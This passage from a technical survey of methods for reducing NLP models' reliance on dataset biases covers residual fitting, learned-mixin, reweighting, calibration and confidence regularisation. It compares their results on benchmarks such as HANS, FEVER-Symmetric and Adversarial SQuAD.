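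The table gives F1 scores, which here measure word overlap between the predicted and correct answers. The last two rows use a variant of the method that learns how much weight to give the bias-only model on each example, with a penalty that keeps this weight from falling to zero.

| | Adversarial SQuAD | Ordinary SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 42.5 | 80.6 |
| Residual fitting, general features | 44.4 | 78.2 |
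| Residual fitting, tailored features | 47.2 | 78.6 |
| Learned trust, general features | 48.3 | 74.1 |
| Learned trust, tailored features | 51.8 | 75.9 |

Tailoring the features more than doubled the gain with plain residual fitting, from 1.9 points to 4.6, and raised it from 5.8 to 9.3 with learned trust. The tailored features are also narrower and reduce performance on ordinary SQuAD less, as expected, since they capture less of what the task needs. But the reason for narrowing them in this particular way came from how the test was built. Someone who knew only that SQuAD models overuse shared words would have had no reason to exclude pronouns.

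Clark and colleagues acknowledge relying on such knowledge. They recommend features that predict the label in training but are "known to be uncorrelated or anticorrelated" with it on the test set. They contrast this with generating extra training examples that resemble the test set, which would easily solve Adversarial SQuAD or HANS. They also say they used test scores to set the penalty's strength, because they had no other data with a similar shift.

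Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, object to both practices in work on VQA-CP. For that dataset, the only input to Clark and colleagues' bias-only model is the question's type, one of 65 based on its opening words, which the designers had also used to split the data. Teney and colleagues argue that most methods for VQA-CP similarly exploit its known construction, and that many would fail or need considerable rework if the bias lay elsewhere, such as in the images. They also argue that choosing settings on the test set defeats its purpose, which is to simulate unknown data.

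Whether a feature counts as fair prior knowledge depends on where the knowledge came from. Overlap in MNLI qualifies because someone could have found it in the training data, but the exclusion of pronouns does not. The fairest result in the Adversarial SQuAD experiment is therefore the lowest one, 44.4 for plain residual fitting with general features, because it doesn't depend on the distractors' wording or on settings chosen using the test data. The 51.8 result estimates how well the method can work when someone knows exactly how the data will change.

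In another experiment, Clark and colleagues took more care to keep the bias-only model narrow. They removed all questions about people, or all questions about places, from the training data of a trivia dataset and then tested on those questions. The bias-only model's only input was labels marking the names of people, places and organisations in the passage. Without a correction, it would also have learned that answers tend to be names, which is true of the test questions too. They therefore gave every other word the average score of the names, so that the model scored some kinds of name above others but did not score names in general above other words.

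### Capacity and overfitting

One also has to choose how powerful the bias-only model should be. Most early work used a small classifier for every bias, on the assumption that biases are easy to learn. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, tested this assumption with bias-only models ranging from logistic regression to BERT-base, the same size as their main model. They trained each bias-only model on examples that have a given bias feature. They chose among these models using held-out examples that have the feature but not the label it suggests, such as non-entailment pairs whose hypothesis words all occur in the premise. These examples can come from a development set, so the method needs no outside challenge set.

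On those overlap pairs from MNLI, the main model's accuracy was 28.6% with standard training and 38.9% after debiasing with logistic regression as the bias-only model. It was 45.3% with BERT-tiny, the smallest BERT, and 37.8% with BERT-base. In-distribution accuracy fell from 83.8% to 80.0% with BERT-tiny. On FEVER, BERT-base was the best bias-only model for the bias in the claims, and BERT-tiny was the best for the bias in the evidence sentences. Zhao and colleagues conclude that no single model size suits every bias.

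The evidence for particular sizes is weaker than the evidence for the general point. Each figure is an average of three runs, and several differences between neighbouring sizes are smaller than the spread between runs. The result for FEVER's claims is also partly circular, because the researchers defined the difficult claims as those that a BERT-base model misclassified when given only the claim.

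A powerful bias-only model can also memorise the labels of its training examples, which are usually the same examples the main model learns from. It will then predict those labels confidently for reasons unrelated to the bias, and the main model will receive almost no gradient from those examples. Clark and colleagues warn of this but expect simple bias-only models to be safe. A standard precaution in statistics is to split the training data into parts and score each part with a model trained on the others.

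Near-perfect predictions from the bias-only model cause problems even when they reflect the bias. *Think Twice* (2023), a study of shortcuts in question answering, used trained networks as bias-only models and found that they often gave probabilities close to 1 on biased examples. This pushed the main model to avoid the correct answer on those examples. The researchers rescaled the bias-only probabilities into a narrower range, which they chose by the debiased model's performance on validation data.

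*Guide the Learner* (2023) points out that a correct prediction from the bias-only model also doesn't prove that the example is biased, because some correct predictions are luck. For example, He and colleagues' hypothesis-only model scores 52.5% on MNLI. A model that knew the answer to 29% of the pairs and guessed among three labels on the rest would do about as well, and nearly half of its correct answers would be guesses. *Guide the Learner* therefore also compares which words the two models rely on. Residual fitting has a partial safeguard, because a bias-only model that is guessing should give each label a probability of about one third, and the example then has its usual effect on training. This works only if the bias-only model's probabilities match how often it is right.

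### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies of the labels, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. For tasks with two labels, Xiong and colleagues proved two results about what happens when a bias-only model is not well calibrated. Both concern the ideal main model, which divides the probabilities in the training data by those of the bias-only model.

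The second theorem is simpler. Let p be the probability of a label given the whole input, in the training data, and let B be the bias-only model's probability for that label. The main model chooses the label if p / B is greater than (1 − p) / (1 − B), which is true exactly when p is greater than B. So the main model departs from the best prediction for data like the training data whenever the bias-only model is more confident in that prediction than the whole input justifies. Debiasing requires some of these departures, but an overconfident bias-only model causes too many.

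In the earlier example with two cues, the bias cue's label was correct 69% of the time when the cues disagreed and 97% when they agreed. If the bias-only model gives that label any probability between those figures, the main model makes the same choices as it would with the accurate 90%. Below 69%, the main model follows the bias cue even when the task cue contradicts it, so debiasing has no effect on its choices. Above 97%, as in the earlier case of 99%, it rejects the bias cue's label even when both cues support it, so it is right only 10% of the time on data like the training data.

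The first theorem describes this tolerance in general. Among examples that receive the same bias-only probability, once the calibration error passes a threshold, the main model's predictions agree less and less with the labels that the stable features support as the error grows. The threshold is lower where those features leave the label uncertain. Xiong and colleagues expect such uncertainty to be common in language tasks, since people often disagree about whether one sentence entails another.

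They then measured the calibration error of existing bias-only models, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. The error was 9.8 percentage points for a model with overlap features on MNLI, 7.1 for a claim-only model on FEVER and 3.0 for a hypothesis-only model on MNLI. They tried two corrections on each model. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by one fitted number, which changes its confidence but never its predicted label. Dirichlet calibration fits a more flexible transformation that can also change the predicted label, and it reduced the three errors to 4.5, 1.7 and 0.9 points.

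The table shows accuracy with BERT as the main model, averaged over five runs. The bias-only model uses overlap features for MNLI and HANS, and only the claim for the two versions of FEVER-Symmetric.

| | MNLI | HANS | Symmetric, version 1 | Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.2 | 61.2 | 56.5 | 63.9 |
| Residual fitting, uncalibrated | 82.8 | 68.1 | 62.0 | 65.9 |
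| With temperature scaling | 83.9 | 69.1 | 63.3 | 66.4 |
| With Dirichlet calibration | 84.1 | 70.7 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

Calibration removed almost all of the accuracy loss on MNLI, as the second theorem predicts for an overconfident bias-only model. The hypothesis-only model was underconfident, and in that case the theorem predicts that calibration lowers in-distribution accuracy. Dirichlet calibration did lower it, from 83.2% to 82.7%, while accuracy on a hard subset stayed at 79.4%.

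The cause of the gains on the challenge sets is less clear. Dirichlet calibration also made the bias-only models more accurate, especially the one with overlap features, which went from 54.8% to 69.9%. Part of the benefit may therefore come from a better model of the bias rather than from better-calibrated confidence. Temperature scaling changes only the confidence, and it improved results by just 0.5 to 1.3 points, which on HANS is less than the spread between runs. On image classification, neither correction helped consistently. Calibrating the bias-only model takes little compute and is usually worth doing, but these experiments do not show that poor calibration is the method's main limitation.

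### Features that are misleading and necessary

The hardest problem is that many bias features are also part of the task. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) compare two examples in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* The review "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" stays positive if the director's name is replaced. The hypothesis "The differential will not grow" is paired with a premise that describes the differential compounding over time, and a reader needs the word "not" to tell whether the two contradict each other. A model should therefore ignore the director's name but use "not", without ever relying on that word alone.

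They make the distinction precise with two probabilities from the theory of causation:

- The probability of necessity concerns examples that have the feature and the label y. It is the probability that the label would change if one replaced the feature with something else that fits the context.
- The probability of sufficiency concerns examples that have neither. It is the probability that adding the feature would make the label y.

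A feature is spurious to the extent that its probability of sufficiency falls short of 1. Spurious features with a low probability of necessity, such as the director's name, are irrelevant to the label. Those with a high probability of necessity, such as negation and word overlap, are necessary. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the hypothesis reduces the overlap and removes the entailment. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) examines a stricter view, on which every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. That view does not distinguish necessary features such as "not" from irrelevant ones such as "Spielberg".

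Joshi and colleagues show that irrelevant and necessary features behave differently in training. They added "!!" to some MNLI hypotheses as an irrelevant feature and used word overlap as a necessary one. They balanced the labels so that neither feature predicted them, then trained RoBERTa-large, a larger successor to BERT, only on examples with the feature and tested it on examples without it, and the reverse. With "!!", accuracy hardly differed between the groups. With overlap, the model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments, even though overlap did not predict the label in training. High-overlap and low-overlap pairs seem to need different skills. Recognising that "the whole week" means "the entire week" takes vocabulary, whereas inferring that a person in northern Canada lives somewhere cold takes knowledge of the world.

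In another experiment, they repeatedly removed the information that a simple classifier used to detect the feature from the model's internal representation. Removing "!!" did little harm, but removing overlap greatly reduced accuracy on pairs with high overlap and no entailment, which are the pairs that debiasing is supposed to help. Residual fitting does not erase features. After product-of-experts training, a simple classifier could still detect overlap with 91.3% accuracy, compared with 90.5% after standard training.

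A necessary feature, however, breaks the independence assumption behind residual fitting, because its meaning depends on the words around it. A second difficulty is that the link between "not" and contradiction in MNLI comes partly from the workers' habit of using "not" to write contradictions and partly from the tendency of negating a statement to contradict it. A bias-only model trained on "not" learns the combined effect, and residual fitting then discounts both parts. On new data where only the habit was absent, the main model would rely too little on negation.

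Joshi and colleagues also doubt that failure on a challenge set always shows reliance on the bias feature. RoBERTa-large correctly labelled 56.2% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS, but 93.6% of the non-entailed MNLI pairs with similarly high overlap. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice and "probably" at the start of a sentence, and a model may fail because it has not learned them. A bias-only model built on overlap cannot supply that knowledge, though it can make the main model give more weight to the few training examples that do.

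### Using the bias instead of discarding it

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, argue that bias features b are worth using whenever they contain information about the label that the stable content c does not, so that p(y | c, b) differs from p(y | c). The best predictor that uses both b and c then has a lower expected loss than the best predictor that uses c alone. For example, if a blurred photograph could show a cow or a camel, a person would look at the background, since grass suggests a cow and sand suggests a camel.

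Their method rests on an equation that closely resembles residual fitting. For two labels, with each score being a logarithm of odds, and with b and c independent given the label,

score(y | c, b) = score(y | b) + [score(y | c) − score(y)]

The part in brackets stays the same when the data change, even if some labels become more common. An ideal main model learns this part from residual fitting, which drops the first term at test time. Li and colleagues re-estimate the first term for the new data and add it back.

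They do this without new labels. The content model first guesses labels for the new images, and the bias model learns to predict those guesses, ŷ, from the background. Since some guesses are wrong, a correction follows, which Li and colleagues take from an earlier method called Stable Feature Boosting:

p(y = 1 | b) = [p(ŷ = 1 | b) + h₀ − 1] / (h₀ + h₁ − 1)

h₁ and h₀ are the content model's accuracies on training examples with label 1 and label 0. If both are 0.8 and the content model predicts "cow" for 62% of the new images with grass, the corrected probability of a cow given grass is 0.42 / 0.6, or 70%. In the two-cue example, if the bias cue became right only 10% of the time, the debiased model would still score 80%, but a model that re-estimated the cue's accuracy could score 90% by predicting the opposite of what the cue indicates.

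The method averaged 83.4% on PACS, compared with 78.0% for standard training and 81.5% for the best competing method. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and models train on three of these styles and are tested on the fourth. On two larger benchmarks, the method beat the best competitor by only 0.3 and 0.2 points. It needs training data from several distinct sources and unlabelled examples from the new one, whereas residual fitting needs neither. It also has to separate content from bias inside the model, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for doing so are hard to verify in practice. Their real-world tests use only images, and separating an animal from its background is much easier than separating the word "not" from the meaning of a sentence.

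## Combining the two models and setting how strongly the bias is discounted

The plain product divides out exactly what the bias-only model predicts. This discounts the bias by the right amount only if the bias-only model's probabilities are accurate and the bias is equally reliable in every kind of example. Researchers can rarely be sure of either condition in natural data, so they have tried several other ways of using the bias-only model.

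In the table, B_k, M_k and C_k are the bias-only, main and combined probabilities for label k, y is the correct label, and p_k is the training-data probability of label k given the whole input. The last column shows what the main model would learn with unlimited data and flexibility, before rescaling. The text below explains g, H and S_k.

| Method | Loss for one example | Ideal main model |
|---|---|---|
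| Standard training | −log M_y | p_k |
| Plain product | −log C_y, where C_k ∝ B_k · M_k | p_k / B_k |
| Product with strength exponent α | −log C_y, where C_k ∝ B_k^α · M_k | p_k / B_k^α |
| Learned-mixin | −log C_y, where C_k ∝ B_k^g · M_k and g depends on the input | p_k / B_k^g, for any g |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | the same, plus w · H | the same, with a larger g |
| Inverse reweighting | −(1 / B_y) · log M_y | p_k / B_k |
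| Reweighting by 1 − B_y | −(1 − B_y) · log M_y | p_k · (1 − B_k) |
| Debiased focal loss | −(1 − B_y)^γ · log M_y | p_k · (1 − B_k)^γ |
| Dropping examples | −log M_y if the bias-only model's top label is wrong, otherwise 0 | p_k, but 0 for the bias-only model's top label |
| Confidence regularisation | −(S_1 · log M_1 + … + S_K · log M_K) | same order of labels as p_k, with less confidence |

The entry for the plain product is the result from Xiong and colleagues given earlier, which they show also holds for inverse reweighting. The other reweighting rows follow from a general property of cross-entropy. If each example with label k has weight v_k, the average loss is lowest when M_k is proportional to p_k · v_k.

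### A fixed strength

An exponent α above 1 strengthens the discount, one below 1 weakens it, and setting α to 0 gives standard training. In the earlier two-cue example, where the bias-only model's odds are 9 to 1, the main model follows the task cue in every case if α is between 0.37 and 1.63. If α is lower, the model follows the bias cue when the cues disagree. If α is higher, it predicts against the bias cue's label even when both cues support that label. The range narrows as the task cue becomes weaker relative to the bias cue.

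Temperature scaling does the same thing, since dividing scores by T raises the probabilities to the power 1/T. Xiong and colleagues varied T by hand from 0.7 to 1.5, which corresponds to exponents from about 1.4 down to 0.7. The main model's in-distribution accuracy on MNLI rose as the discount weakened.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues introduced α when they trained on SNLI and tested on other inference datasets, which share SNLI's biases to different degrees. They tried values from 0.4 to 5 and chose one for each dataset using its labelled development examples. Without such examples, it is reasonable to fit T on data like the training data instead, because this at least corrects the bias-only model's confidence.

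They also extended the product to several biases by multiplying in one bias-only model for each. They preferred this to a single classifier on all the features, which could learn relations between the biases. The multiplication is exact only if the biases are independent given the label. If two bias-only models partly detect the same pattern, the product discounts it twice.

Another way to discount the bias less strongly is to add standard cross-entropy to the product's loss. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, gave it a weight of 0.3, with a very small BERT as the bias-only model. With the product alone, in-distribution accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.4%. Adding cross-entropy raised it to 83.3% but lost about half of the gain on non-entailed HANS pairs. On SQuAD, the addition improved both ordinary and adversarial scores. Sanh and colleagues suggest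 that the small model had learned more of the real task on SQuAD, so that removing everything it had learned did harm.

### Three planted biases

Clark and colleagues compared four of the methods on MNLI with a planted token before each hypothesis. They used three versions:

- **Indicator**, the test described earlier: the token matches the correct label 80% of the time.
- **Excluder**: the token matches the correct label only 3% of the time, so it usually rules one label out.
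- **Dependent**: a second token, at the end of the hypothesis, reveals whether the first is informative. In 80% of examples the second token is "0" and the first matches the label with 90% probability. In the rest, the second token is "1" and the first is random.

The bias-only model sees only the first token in all three. Each cell gives accuracy when the token is random, then accuracy when it is as informative as in training.

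| | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.4 / 86.5 | 68.1 / 83.6 | 63.2 / 87.9 |
| Reweighting by 1 − B_y | 75.4 / 82.7 | 70.4 / 83.3 | 69.8 / 85.5 |
| Plain product | 76.3 / 81.3 | 77.3 / 80.4 | 71.9 / 85.0 |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3 / 81.4 | 77.8 / 78.9 | 75.8 / 77.7 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 76.8 / 77.7 | 77.9 / 78.6 | 75.8 / 76.7 |
| Training without the bias | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 |

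All the methods handle Indicator. In Dependent, the plain product recovers only about half of the lost accuracy, because the bias-only model cannot distinguish the two kinds of example. Across the training set, the first token names the correct label about 79% of the time. The bias-only model therefore always favours the label named by the first token over each of the others by about 7.4 to 1, and the ideal main model divides by these odds on every example.

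Where the second token is "1", the first token gives no information about the label, so there is no bias to divide out. Dividing by 7.4 anyway means that, if the sentences themselves gave no clue, the ideal main model would give the first token's label a probability of only 6%, when the correct figure is 33%. Where the second token is "0", the true odds are 18 to 1 in favour of the first token's label, so dividing by 7.4 still leaves odds of 2.4 to 1. The main model therefore relies on the first token in most examples and answers against it in the others.

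Clark and colleagues saw the second effect in their trained network, which gave the first token's label an average probability of 22.5% when the second token was "1". They call this overcompensation. When the main model can detect from the input that the bias-only model will be wrong, it subtracts from its own scores what the bias-only model will add. At test time the bias-only model's scores are no longer added, but the main model still subtracts them.

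The same is possible on MNLI itself, where a main model can learn that word overlap is misleading when only the premise has a negation. A bias-only model can't learn this from overlap features alone.

### Letting the main model decide how far to trust the bias

Learned-mixin addresses overcompensation by replacing the fixed exponent with g, a number that the main model computes for each example. Clark and colleagues take a weighted sum a of the values in the main model's last hidden layer and set g = log(1 + e^a). Because g is always positive, the main model cannot use it to reverse the bias-only model's predictions. The weights in the sum are trained along with the rest of the main model.

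In the Dependent test, g was 0.00 when the second token was "1" and averaged 1.91 otherwise. Where the first token was random, the main model gave its label 34.5%, close to the correct 33%. A g above 1 makes sense for the other examples because the first token is more reliable there than the bias-only model's average suggests.

The method also detected differences in how reliable the bias was on VQA-CP. The usual training answer to questions beginning "How many" is "2". The method set g to 5.61 for "How many animals?", where that answer was correct, but to 0.17 for "How many birds?", where the answer was 17.

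The weakness of learned-mixin is that the loss does not determine g. A main model that learns p_k / B_k with g at 1 produces the same combined probabilities, and so the same loss, as one that learns p_k, bias included, with g at 0. But the second is what standard training would produce. Xiong and colleagues therefore exclude learned-mixin from their guarantee about the ideal main model.

Clark and colleagues found that g fell close to zero in their two question-answering experiments. On Adversarial SQuAD with the tailored features, g averaged 0.13, and the model did no better than one with standard training.

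To prevent this, they added a penalty, w · H, where w sets the penalty's strength and H is the entropy of the bias-only probabilities after raising them to the power g and rescaling them. Entropy is highest when all labels have equal probability. A larger g makes the probabilities less equal, which lowers the penalty. For example, bias-only probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.03. With g at 5, they become about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01, and the entropy falls to 0.31.

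The penalty raised the average g from 0.13 to 5.16 on Adversarial SQuAD and from 0.25 to 5.01 on the trivia questions about places. Clark and colleagues attribute the high values to weak bias-only models. On SQuAD, for instance, the bias-only model gives every word in a sentence the same score, and multiplying these flat predictions by a large number often does no harm.

But nothing in the loss stops g from growing too large, because a flexible main model can compensate for any value. In the two-cue example, a g of 5 would make the main model reject the bias cue's label every time. Researchers therefore have to find the right w by experiment. Clark and colleagues used test scores to choose their values, which range from 0.005 to 2.0.

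A value of w that suits one bias can be wrong for another on the same dataset. *Mind the Trade-off* reports MNLI results with w fixed at 0.03. In-distribution accuracy dropped only mildly when the bias-only model used overlap features, but it fell from 84.3% to 80.5% when that model took the hypothesis as input.

Learned-mixin is most useful when the bias is clearly more reliable in some examples than in others and labelled data with a similar shift is available for setting w. Without such data, one can train it without the penalty and check the average g. If that average is near zero, the plain product is safer. Calibration also works less well with learned-mixin than with the product. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments with overlap features, calibration lowered learned-mixin's accuracy on HANS.

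### Weighting examples instead of multiplying probabilities

Reweighting leaves the main model's probabilities alone and changes how much each example counts. To see how its gradients differ from those of residual fitting, take a task with two labels. Let m be the main model's score for the correct label minus its score for the other one, and let s be the same difference for the bias-only model. With σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)), the gradient on m is

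- σ(m) − 1 in standard training,
- (1 − B_y) · [σ(m) − 1] in reweighting,
- σ(m + s) − 1 in residual fitting.

Reweighting multiplies the standard gradient by a constant, while residual fitting shifts the point at which the gradient fades out. The following cases show the difference:

| | Standard | Reweighting by 1 − B_y | Residual fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-only model gives the correct label 0.7%, main model gives it 99.3% | −0.007 | −0.007 | −0.50 |
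| Bias-only model gives the correct label 90%, main model gives it 10% | −0.90 | −0.09 | −0.50 |

In the first row, the main model already has the right answer, so reweighting barely changes it. Residual fitting keeps raising the main model's score until it outweighs the bias-only model's mistake. In the second row, the main model has moved too far against a bias that happens to be right. Residual fitting corrects this strongly, while reweighting has little effect because it assigned the example a low weight in advance.

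With two labels, 1 − B_y is the bias-only probability of the other label, so the ideal main model is the same as for the product. With three labels the ideal main models differ, which explains the Excluder result. There the bias-only model gives the label named by the token 3% and each of the others 48.5%, so the weight is about 0.52 for 97% of the examples and 0.97 for the rest. Because the weights are nearly uniform, they change little. Each of the other labels is 16 times as likely as the named one in the training data, and still 8.6 times as likely after reweighting. In the Indicator test, the same scheme reduces the ratio between the more and less likely labels from 8 to 1.8, so it does almost as well as the product.

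Clark and colleagues conclude that reweighting methods need at least a few bias-free examples. Inverse reweighting, with weights of 1/B_y, would in theory remove the Excluder bias completely. But it has to weight 3% of the examples 16 times as heavily as the others, so the result depends on a small and possibly noisy part of the data.

Weights of 1/B_y also have no upper limit, unlike the gradients in residual fitting. In one experiment by Xiong and colleagues with an overconfident bias-only model, the standard deviation of in-distribution MNLI accuracy over five runs was 4.8 points with inverse reweighting and 0.2 with the product. Temperature scaling reduced the standard deviation for inverse reweighting to 0.5. With less overconfident bias-only models, the two methods gave similar results, as expected from their shared ideal solution.

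**Debiased focal loss**, from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, raises the weight 1 − B_y to a power γ, which is 2 by default. Setting γ = 1 gives the reweighting that Clark and colleagues tested. When there are several biases, the method first averages the bias-only models' probabilities.

No single γ is right for every bias, as the last column of the first table shows. In the Indicator test, γ = 1 leaves the token's label ahead by 1.8 to 1, and γ = 2 puts it behind by 2.5 to 1. Canceling the bias exactly would take a γ of about 1.4 in that test, but 4.4 in the Excluder test. A larger γ also lowers in-distribution accuracy, especially for weaker networks. On SNLI with γ = 2, BERT fell from 90.5% to 89.6%, but InferSent, an older model that encodes each sentence separately, fell from 84.2% to 73.5%. InferSent scored 80.4% with the plain product.

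Reweighting needs only one stored number per example and no change to the model's output, so it is the easiest method to add to existing training code. It is sensible to try first when there are two labels, or when a strong bias has plenty of counterexamples. For BERT on HANS, it did better than Clark and colleagues' other methods, though the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

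**Weighting by confidence alone** is the scheme that Mathew calls product of experts. Each example's weight is 1 divided by the bias-only model's highest probability raised to the power 1.5, rescaled so that the average weight is 1. Since this weight depends on the input but not on the label, the ideal main model is p_k, as in standard training, and any debiasing has to come from the limits of the data and the network.

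With ELECTRA-small, a 14-million-parameter model, accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.3% to 89.1%, and agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in the text and 45.8% in a table. Only the lower figure is consistent with the 45.0% agreement, because two models that are right on 57.7% and 89.1% of the same examples must agree on at least 46.8%.

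The paper uses behavioural tests made for the study and 150 SNLI test pairs with negation and high overlap, but no standard challenge set such as HANS or the hard subset of SNLI. Accuracy on the 150 pairs rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six pairs. The plot comparing different exponents shows a simulation, and neither it nor the test results are evidence about residual fitting.

Dropping every example that the bias-only model labels correctly is the extreme form of reweighting. In He and colleagues' experiments, even with the hypothesis-only model, dropping these examples lowered BERT's accuracy to 71.2% on SNLI and 65.5% on MNLI, whereas residual fitting lowered it by at most one point.

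The loss of data is only part of the reason. A main model that fitted the remaining examples perfectly would never choose the bias-only model's top label, so it could be right only where the bias-only model is wrong. The bag-of-words model is wrong on 18.8% of SNLI examples, which is not far below ESIM's score after dropping. Dropping examples makes sense only when one can separate biased from unbiased examples cleanly, as in the ideal case of the leak test.

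### Confidence regularisation

All the methods so far give up some of what the biased examples could teach. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) proposes an alternative that keeps every example and its label but lowers the confidence the main model should have in it:

1. Train a "teacher" with the same architecture as the main model, using standard training.
2. For each training example, let β be B_y, the bias-only model's probability for the correct label.
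3. Raise the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − β and rescale them. The results are the targets S_k.
4. Train the main model to match these targets instead of the labels.

Suppose the teacher gives three labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The target for the first label is 0.47 if β is 0.8, and 0.87 if β is 0.1. Computing the targets takes one pass, and there is no setting for how strongly to discount the bias.

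The table shows in-distribution accuracy with BERT. The bias-only model reads only the hypothesis for MNLI and only the claim for FEVER. For QQP, a dataset for detecting duplicate questions on Quora, the bias-only model uses word overlap.

| | MNLI | FEVER | QQP, duplicates | QQP, non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.3 | 85.8 | 88.4 | 92.5 |
| Plain product | 83.5 | 83.3 | 80.8 | 93.5 |
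| Learned-mixin with penalty | 80.5 | 83.1 | 77.5 | 91.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.6 | 86.4 | 85.0 | 91.5 |

With overlap features, confidence regularisation also kept MNLI accuracy at the original 84.3% and raised HANS accuracy by about as much as the product did. It reduced the main model's calibration error on MNLI from 9.0 to 5.4 points, compared with 7.7 for the product.

In-distribution accuracy holds up because flattening never changes the order of the teacher's probabilities. A main model that matched its targets perfectly would therefore choose the same labels as the teacher on data like the training data. In the two-cue example, it would still pick the bias cue's label when the cues disagree, but with 57% confidence instead of 69%. Any gain on a challenge set must come from how the network generalizes from the softer targets to unfamiliar sentences, and no theorem guarantees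 that it will generalize well.

Part of the gain comes from distillation, which means training a model on another model's probabilities, rather than from the bias-only model. Training on the teacher's unflattened probabilities raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 64.4%, compared with 69.1% for the full method. Distillation may also pass on the teacher's biases.

Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, distilled models trained with eight debiasing methods, including products with a hypothesis-only model. The students usually relied on dataset biases more than their teachers did. They were more accurate in-distribution than models trained without a teacher, but about equally accurate on challenge data. Cheng and colleagues found that debiasing carries over best when teacher and student are similar in size, as they are in confidence regularisation, which they did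 not test.

Confidence regularisation works poorly on QQP, where overlap features alone predict almost 80% of the training labels correctly. For 53% of the examples they do so with a probability above 0.8, compared with 12% on MNLI. Most targets are therefore nearly uniform, and the main model has little to learn from. The method suits cases where in-distribution accuracy must not fall and the training data contains enough examples without the bias.

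### Freezing the bias-only model or training it jointly

With a frozen bias-only model, one can inspect and calibrate its probabilities before using them, and compute them once for the whole training set. Joint training takes a single run, which Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues find convenient. At the start, the bias-only model gives every label about the same probability, so the main model begins with the gradients of standard training. The discount grows only as the bias-only model learns.

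Xiong and colleagues left joint training out of their study because the bias-only model's effect is hard to measure when both models are changing. On HANS, the product that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained jointly scored 66.3%, and the one that Clark and colleagues trained with a frozen bias-only model scored 67.9%. The two used different features, so the comparison doesn't settle which method is better. Freezing the bias-only model is the better default because it makes faults easier to find.

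One useful check for such faults, taken from the Dependent test, is whether the main model's average probability for the label suggested by the bias feature differs from chance on examples where that feature is uninformative.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy falls sharply | The bias-only model is overconfident or has learned part of the task | Calibrate it, narrow its features, lower α, add some standard cross-entropy, or try confidence regularisation |
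| The main model gives the label suggested by the bias less than chance | Overcompensation, because the bias is reliable only in some examples or the discount is too strong | Try learned-mixin, or lower α or γ |
| Learned-mixin performs like standard training, with g near zero | The main model has switched the bias-only model off | Add the entropy penalty, or return to the plain product |
| g is far above 1 and in-distribution accuracy falls | The entropy penalty is too strong | Reduce w |
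| Reweighting has almost no effect | The correct label gets a similar bias-only probability in nearly every example | Use the product |
| Results vary widely between runs of inverse reweighting | A few examples have very large weights | Calibrate the bias-only model, or use the product |
| Accuracy falls to chance or below after dropping examples | The remaining examples contain the opposite bias | Use the product on the full data |
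| The main model hardly learns, and its gradients are tiny from the start | The bias-only model predicts nearly every training label, through memorisation or because counterexamples are missing | Score each example with a bias-only model trained on other examples, or collect counterexamples |
| Most targets in confidence regularisation are nearly uniform | Too few training examples are free of the bias | Add examples without the bias |

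## Measuring the gain on the challenge set for the targeted bias

The usual evidence that residual fitting works is a higher score on the challenge set built for the targeted bias. Clark et al. and Karimi Mahabadi et al. published most of the early results. Each table cell gives accuracy on the challenge set, then in-distribution accuracy. The main model is BERT, except for VQA-CP and TriviaQA-CP, where it is an older network designed for the task. TriviaQA-CP is the trivia experiment described earlier, whose training data omits either questions about places or questions about people. Its scores count only exact matches.

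| Challenge set | Standard training | Plain product | Another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, frozen bias-only model | 62.4 / 84.2 | 67.9 / 83.0 | 69.2 / 83.5 (reweighting by 1 − B_y) |
| HANS, joint training | 61.9 / 84.5 | 66.3 / 84.2 | 69.3 / 84.0 (focal loss) |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 56.5 / 86.0 | 66.3 / 86.5 | 64.0 / 83.1 (focal loss) |
| SNLI hard subset | 80.5 / 90.5 | 82.2 / 90.1 | 83.0 / 89.6 (focal loss) |
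| MNLI hard subset, mismatched | 77.6 / 84.5 | 79.2 / 84.9 | 78.9 / 84.9 (focal loss) |
| VQA-CP | 39.2 / – | 39.9 / – | 52.1 / – (learned-mixin with penalty) |
| TriviaQA-CP, places | 41.2 / 59.3 | 44.4 / 60.0 | 47.8 / 57.7 (learned-mixin with penalty) |
| TriviaQA-CP, people | 39.7 / 55.3 | 40.6 / 55.2 | 44.4 / 54.8 (learned-mixin with penalty) |

The results with a frozen bias-only model, VQA-CP and TriviaQA-CP come from Clark and colleagues, and the rest from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues.

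The plain product raises every challenge score, by between 0.7 and 9.8 points. In-distribution accuracy changes by anywhere from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 0.8. On TriviaQA-CP, the gain is smaller for people than for places. Clark and colleagues suspect that their main model has trouble telling people from other named things, such as organisations. If so, it never learned a strong preference against people, so there was less bias to remove.

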